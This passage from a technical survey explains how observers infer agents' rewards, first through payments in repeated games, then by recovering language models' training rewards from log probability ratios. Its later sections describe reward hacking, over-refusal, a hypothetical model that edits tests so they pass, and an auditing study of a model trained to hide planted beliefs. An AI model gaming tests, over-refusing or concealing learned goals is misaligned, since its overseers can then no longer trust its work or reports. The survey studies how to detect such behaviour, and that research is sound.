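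By round $t$, the agent has explored on the order of $\sqrt t$ times, so its estimates for unpopular options may be off by about $t^{-1/4}$. The probability that a random offer leaves two options that close together is about the same size. In rounds with random offers, the proven limit on the agent's mistakes therefore falls only like $t^{-1/4}$, which is too slow. But random offers become rare, and multiplying this limit by their frequency gives $t^{-(3/4-w)}$, which falls fast enough for the agent to qualify only if $w$ is at most 1/4.

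If the observer made random offers in every round, the formula for $\lambda_t$ would allow an error of about $t^{-1/6}$, but this proof would no longer show that the agent meets the condition.

"Any algorithm" thus means any algorithm whose mistakes become rare quickly enough, which low regret alone doesn't guarantee. An explore-then-commit agent, whose choices reveal no reward gaps to a passive observer, fails this condition because it chooses at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds.

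In the simulations, a power company paid an aggregator, a firm that pools the batteries of homes and electric cars, to keep capacity in reserve. The aggregator chose among 5 or 10 levels of reserve in each hourly session, for up to 40,000 sessions. The estimates of its profits approached the true values in both cases, and longer contracts brought the payments closer to the ideal, although this was harder with 10 levels. The simulated aggregator used the same algorithm as in the proof, so these results don't show how well the method works with other algorithms.

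The theory does little to explain the good results. The formula for the safety margin contains a constant that exceeds three trillion for the simulation with 5 levels, while the largest allowed payment was 60. The bound depends heavily on the number of options because the proof counts only random offers that pay little for all but two of them. At the simulation's settings, going from 5 to 10 options makes $\alpha$ about 33,000 times smaller.

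### Making all options equally attractive

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the condition on individual choices with a limit on regret. The agent's total regret over $T$ rounds, including payments, must never exceed $C\sqrt T$. Many standard algorithms guarantee this.

The agent now chooses before it sees the payments, so it can only learn about them from experience. The observer can't simply raise the payment for B until the agent switches, because the agent's response also depends on earlier payments. If the agent has so far earned 100 more than any fixed option would have, it could choose arbitrarily for about 100 rounds and still have no regret.

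Zhang and colleagues solve this by keeping the sum of the offered payments fixed. After each round, the observer lowers the payment for the option the agent took and raises the others. Suppose A, B and C are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and all payments start at 1. If the agent takes A, the payment for A might fall to 0.98 while the other two rise to 1.01. The payments average out at the levels that make the three options equally attractive:

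| Option | Reward | Average payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| C | 0 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The observer reads the gaps of 0.4 and 1 directly from the payments.

The proof treats the process as a contest in which the observer tries to keep the agent's earnings low. It subtracts a constant from the rewards so that they average zero, and reward plus payment then averages exactly 1 across the options. The observer's rule is a no-regret algorithm, so the agent can't earn much more than 1 per round, which is what it would get if the options were equally attractive. The agent also has low regret, so no option can have been worth much more than the agent earned. This means no option's average total is far above 1, and since the totals average 1, none can be far below it either.

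With $m$ options, an error of $\epsilon$ takes at most on the order of

$$\frac{m^3+C^2m^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds. With three options and $C=1$, the guaranteed error is about 0.06 after 10,000 rounds and 0.006 after a million, ignoring constants. A tenfold reduction therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds, not a trillion times as many.

But the method is expensive. Once the options are equally attractive, the agent takes each about equally often, so the observer pays about 1 per round, as much as the best option is worth. Zhang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the total payment needed grows about as fast as the number of rounds.

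In a game, an agent's reward also depends on what the others do. Zhang and colleagues study one agent at a time and pay the others to hold their actions fixed. They also send each agent a signal in every round and assume that the agent has low regret for each signal separately. Without this assumption, an agent could earn enough in earlier rounds to keep its overall regret low whatever it did when its turn came, so its behaviour then would reveal nothing. The number of rounds needed is still proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, but it also grows with a power of $M$, the number of possible combinations of actions.

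### The limit set by regret

No payment scheme can do much better than $1/\epsilon^2$ under this assumption. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents that behave identically. Their rewards differ slightly, but the first agent acts as if it had the second agent's rewards, using an algorithm with lower regret.

Suppose $C=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, so each agent may have a total regret of up to 100. The first agent values A at 0.3 more than B but acts as if the gap were 0.305. Its algorithm has a regret of at most 50 when measured by the rewards it pretends to have. The difference of 0.005 adds at most 50 over 10,000 rounds, so the agent stays within its limit. The second agent really has a gap of 0.305 and makes the same choices, so the observer can't tell the two apart, whatever it pays.

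In general, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $C^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds. Allowing for regret also widened the range of possible values in the advertising auctions, but here the range shrinks as the record grows. This is because the agent's average regret over $T$ rounds falls like $1/\sqrt T$, and the observer can choose payments that would make larger discrepancies costly.

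The limited information in each round gives a second lower bound. If the agents always take definite actions, one round reveals at most $\log M$ bits, where $M$ is the number of possible combinations of actions. With $n$ agents, learning the whole game to precision $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $nM\log(1/\epsilon)/\log M$ rounds, so a game with many combinations of actions is slow to learn even at low precision.

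The regret limit also rules out large misrepresentations of the rewards. If an agent with three options overstated the value of one by 0.1, its regret under this payment scheme would be about 0.03 per round, or more than 300 after 10,000 rounds, three times the limit in the example. But an agent that gains by misleading the observer has no reason to keep its regret low, so assuming low regret excludes strategic agents and leaves the problem they pose unsolved.

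### Influence without payments

Payments matter because an observer who can influence the agent only by playing a game with it may learn much less. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study such an observer, who wants to earn at least its *Stackelberg value*, the average payoff it could get by committing to the best fixed strategy while the other player responds optimally.

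An observer who knows the other player's payoffs can, under mild conditions, get arbitrarily close to this value against a no-regret learner. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that this is impossible in general when the payoffs are unknown, even if the observer has narrowed them down to two candidates. For some pair of candidates, whatever strategy the observer uses, some no-regret algorithm for the learner makes the observer's loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds under one of the two. The observer can't learn the payoffs accurately enough to avoid this.

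The problem becomes solvable with more information about the algorithm. For example, it can be solved if the learner has two actions and its payoff increases with every update, or if the learner uses stochastic mirror ascent, a standard method, with known settings.

### Testing one payment at a time

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to the simpler idea of searching for the payment at which an agent switches. The observer labels each test with a new *context*, and the agent starts learning afresh in each one, so earlier successes can't offset arbitrary choices later.

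For each option, the observer keeps a range that contains the option's gap from the best one. It tests two payments, one on each side of the range's midpoint, and counts how often the agent takes the option. Suppose the gap is 0.4, the initial range is 0 to 1, and $C=1$. Then the first two tests offer 0.25 and 0.75 for 256 rounds each, and the agent's regret in each test is at most 16.

At a payment of 0.75, the option is better than any other by at least 0.35. The agent can pass it up at most 45 times without exceeding its regret limit, so it takes the option at least 82 per cent of the time. The observer treats any rate above 75 per cent as evidence that the payment is large enough and, after allowing for regret, concludes that the gap is at most 0.83. At a payment of 0.25, the agent loses only 0.15 each time it takes the option, so that test may be inconclusive. Yorulmaz and Başar prove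 that at least one of the two tests is always conclusive and that each pair of tests reduces the range by at least a sixth.

The tests get longer as the range narrows, so the last few account for most of the rounds. For one agent, the total is on the order of $mC^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, which improves on the 2025 method by at least a factor of $m$. Zhang and colleagues had considered a binary search but expected it to multiply the number of rounds by an additional factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Changing the test lengths avoids this factor. For several agents, the number of rounds grows in proportion to $M$, close to the lower bound, but also with the cube of the number of agents.

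The improvement depends on the agent treating every context as a new problem. That is plausible for software that keeps separate records for each context, but a person would probably remember the previous test.

Both papers use the estimated rewards to steer agents towards outcomes the observer prefers. The observer recommends an action to each agent and pays the agent for following it, setting the payment high enough to allow for errors in the estimates. In the 2025 paper, the observer's average result over $T$ rounds, after payments, is within order $T^{-1/4}$ of the best it could achieve if it knew the game. Yorulmaz and Başar obtain a similar rate for games with several moves, in which the observer sees only the moves actually played. The average payments in their method also go to zero, but only like $T^{-1/8}$, so reducing them tenfold takes about a hundred million times as many rounds.

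## Recovering the training reward of language models, from 2024

With language models, researchers can check an inferred reward against the true one, which they could not do for the click values inferred for advertisers on Bing. Developers first train a model to imitate text, then train it further to give answers that score highly under a reward function, often a second network fitted to human judgements. Researchers can run this second stage with a reward they know, hide it from the inference method and then compare the estimate with it. They can also collect as many answers as they like from the model before and after this stage.

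### What the outputs reveal in the ideal case

The second stage usually includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, which keeps the answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability after training. For each prompt, training maximises

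$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) - \lambda\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. This is the maximum-entropy agent again, with $\lambda$ as its noise level, except that the penalty pulls it towards the starting model instead of towards equal probabilities. As before, the derivative, here $r - \lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0) - \lambda$, has to be the same for every answer at the optimum. Therefore

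$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this formula to train models directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward network. They also showed that $c(x)$ does not affect the trained model. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the model unchanged, so we cannot tell from its outputs whether a good answer to one prompt earns more reward than a good answer to another.

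Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poem, and the model can answer gently or bluntly. The starting model answers gently 10 per cent of the time, the trained model does so 40 per cent of the time, and the penalty weight is 0.5. The log ratios are $\log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$ for the gentle answer and $\log(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$ for the blunt one. Multiplying their difference by the penalty weight gives 0.90, so the gentle answer's reward is 0.90 higher, even though the trained model still answers bluntly 60 per cent of the time.

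This calculation works only if training reached the optimum and the observer knows the starting model and the penalty weight. The table shows what happens in the example when one of these conditions fails.

| Situation | Inferred advantage of the gentle answer |
|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 0.90 |
| Observer ignores the starting model | −0.20 |
| Observer thinks the penalty weight is 1 | 1.79 |
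| Training stopped when the model was gentle 25% of the time | 0.55 |

Using the wrong penalty weight only rescales the reward estimates. Unfinished training is worse if it has progressed further on some prompts than on others, because the inferred reward gaps then shrink unevenly.

Training also covers only a tiny share of possible answers, so the log ratio of any other answer depends on how the network generalises. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward networks, training both on the same preference data with six language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The log ratios were usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Their analysis suggests that the log ratios were less accurate because training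 that raises the log ratio of one answer can leave that of a differently worded answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. The rewards were learned from preference data, not recovered from a finished model, so the evidence about recovery is indirect.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Most experiments take one answer from the trained model and one from the starting model, and fit a reward that ranks the first above the second, without using the probabilities. In the poem example, if one answer in such a pair is gentle and the other blunt, the odds are 6 to 1 that the gentle one came from the trained model (0.4 × 0.9 against 0.6 × 0.1). Since 0.5 × log 6 is 0.90, a softmax model fitted to enough pairs gives the same result as the formula.

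In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried a maximum-margin version of inverse reinforcement learning on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (70 million and 410 million parameters). They trained both to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the hidden reward. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified 500 comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy, and the reward recovered from the larger model did so with 89 per cent accuracy.

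These figures measure agreement with the labels on the comments, not with the hidden reward. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the hidden one, so they must have disagreed with it on some comments. Using 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences in each round of fitting also made the task easier, because that choice of data already pointed to toxicity. The recovered reward was not unique either. Eight versions of it for the smaller model classified about equally well, but some mostly penalised toxic text while others mostly rewarded harmless text.

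Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. The smaller model produced toxic text 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent after training on the hidden reward and 12.4 per cent before training on either. The larger model did so 22.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent after training on the hidden reward, but this match means little because training on the hidden reward had lowered the rate from only 23.7 per cent.

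### The better classifier was further from the truth

Comparing the estimated reward with the hidden reward's scores is a stricter test. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for four models of 135 to 410 million parameters, again trained against a toxicity classifier, with 20,000 pairs of answers for each. Its failure-aware method gives extra weight to pairs that the current estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It finds these pairs either from the estimate's scores or with the help of toxicity labels.

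The table shows the maximum-entropy results for Pythia-410M. The middle column gives the chance that the recovered reward scores a desirable text above an undesirable one. The distance in the last column ignores shifts and changes of scale, and runs from 0 for identical rewards to 2 for exactly opposite ones.

| Method | Correct ranking | Distance from hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5% | 0.71 |
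| Failure-aware, using labels | 90.9% | 0.63 |
| Failure-aware, using its own scores | 92.2% | 0.82 |

The version that ranked texts best was the furthest from the hidden reward, and the distances in the maximum-margin results follow the same pattern. Patel and colleagues write that this version came closest, but their table contradicts this.

They prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. The smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward, and it may not, because a trained model gives better answers on average but not every time. In the poem example, the blunt answer comes from the trained model in one of every seven mixed pairs. These pairs count as failures under an estimate that correctly favours gentleness, and counting each one twice would cut the inferred advantage from 0.90 to 0.55.

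The recovered rewards were still useful. A model trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained on a standard recovered reward and 4 per cent for one trained on the hidden reward.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and included a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They added the pairs in five rounds and took the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But with their prior and their softmax model of the comparisons, new pairs can never widen the distribution, so it would narrow even around a wrong reward.

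The retraining test is more informative. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the hidden reward did, without these faults. Training is a harsh test of a reward because it pushes the model towards answers that the reward overrates. Toxicity may also be an easy reward to recover. When the hidden reward measured helpfulness, the recovered one ranked only about 73 per cent of pairs correctly, and the 8-billion-parameter model did hardly better than the 1-billion-parameter one.

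### Finding reward hacking

Developers especially want to know whether a model has learned *reward hacking*, gaining a high reward in ways nobody intended, such as padding an answer because the reward favours length. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for it in the recovered reward. They train a network to pick out one answer by the trained model from a set that also contains four by the starting model. The network does this best when its score for each answer equals the log ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it estimates the reward in units of the penalty weight.

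The tests used Llama-2-7B, with five different reward models as the hidden reward. The rank correlation between recovered and hidden scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairwise comparisons. The average hidden reward was 2.15 for the starting model, 4.55 for the trained model, and 4.41 for a new model trained on the recovered reward. Direct preference optimization, which copies the trained model without estimating a separate reward, reached 4.52, so the reason to recover the reward is to inspect it.

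Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into contributions from many separate features of the text. They then flag every feature that contributes far more to the reward than usual in answers that people have already identified as hacked. For a model that had learned to be long-winded, the 22 flagged features included needless caveats and restatements. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged part of the reward scored a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, while the reward used in training did so 68 to 72 per cent of the time. In a model that had become too cautious, penalising the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23 to 8 per cent.

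The method needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples, so it can explain a kind of hacking that developers have already noticed but is less likely to find a new one.

### Agents that act in several steps

When a model browses websites or books flights, the replies it gets are unpredictable. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the log ratio then gives an action's *advantage* rather than its reward. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the agent could expect in that state. Advantages and rewards differ by potential shaping. If every action's outcome is certain, the shaping terms cancel over a complete task, and the log ratios add up to the total reward minus a constant. If outcomes are uncertain, the sum leaves out the effect of luck on the reward. For example, an agent may send the same request to an airline twice and get a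 seat only once, but the request has the same log ratio both times.

Oh and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on knowing the starting model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games, had it make 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles, and picked the attempt with the highest average log ratio. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable outcomes, the chosen attempt always succeeded when they used the true starting model. When they substituted a related model, the chosen attempt's success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than that of a random attempt. In FrozenLake, where moves often don't have the intended result, both starting models gave similar, modest gains. The researchers counted solved puzzles and did not compare the log ratios with the hidden reward. Not knowing the starting model is a practical problem because developers seldom release intermediate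 versions of their models.

### Models with no known reward

For commercial models, outsiders have neither the training reward nor the starting model. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead assume a form for the reward, taken from research on human politeness. A speaker who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five chooses among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The speaker weighs three aims: to inform the friend, to please them, and to appear to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. The observer infers the weights from the speaker's choices, which are assumed to follow a softmax rule.

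When Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to be kind, the weights moved in the expected direction, and further than people's do. Versions that reason before answering put more weight on informing. In eight training runs with open models, most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. The fitted weights predicted new choices with half the squared error of random weights (0.03 against 0.06). This supports using them to summarise behaviour in this task, but they may not correspond to anything a model values if it chooses its phrases in a different way than the fit assumes.

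A navigation experiment suggests that this worry is realistic. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, fetch a key and reach a goal in a small maze. They inferred a value for each state from 3,194 moves. With four possible moves, the inferred values predicted 45 per cent of new ones when the model reasoned first, and 29 per cent when it had to move immediately. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but still walked into it. An observer who explains every move by the agent's values would have to conclude that the model wanted to walk into the wall.

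### Training reward and pursued goal

A recovered reward can rank answers much as the hidden one does on prompts like those in the test and still be a different reward. Suppose the hidden reward penalises hostility and the recovered one penalises swearing. If nearly all the hostile test answers contain swear words, the correlation will be high, but a politely worded threat will get a low score from the hidden reward and a high score from the recovered one. As with rewards inferred in a single environment, the error appears only when circumstances change.

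Even a perfect copy of the training reward would not show what the model is trying to do. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests that it cannot alter during training. A model that aims to write correct programs and one that aims to make the tests pass can then behave identically and earn the same reward. If they can later edit the tests, the first will still write the program, but the second may edit the tests instead.

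The experiments with hidden rewards cannot detect this difference, because they score estimates against the training reward. An estimate that correctly describes the first model would favour honest programs over edited tests in the new situation. The training reward gives both a 1, so the comparison would count the estimate as wrong. To test whether a method recovers the goal a model pursues, researchers need a model whose goal they know independently of its training reward.

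In one auditing exercise, researchers gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide them. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that such a model and its earlier version give to each possible next word. The difference between the two scores is the log ratio of the models' probabilities for that word, up to a constant. The words that stood out matched several of the planted beliefs. On Spanish text they included colours, and one planted belief was that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. The comparison can therefore reveal something a model has learned to hide, but a list of words shows only the subject of what it learned. Someone still has to work out whether the model acts on it.
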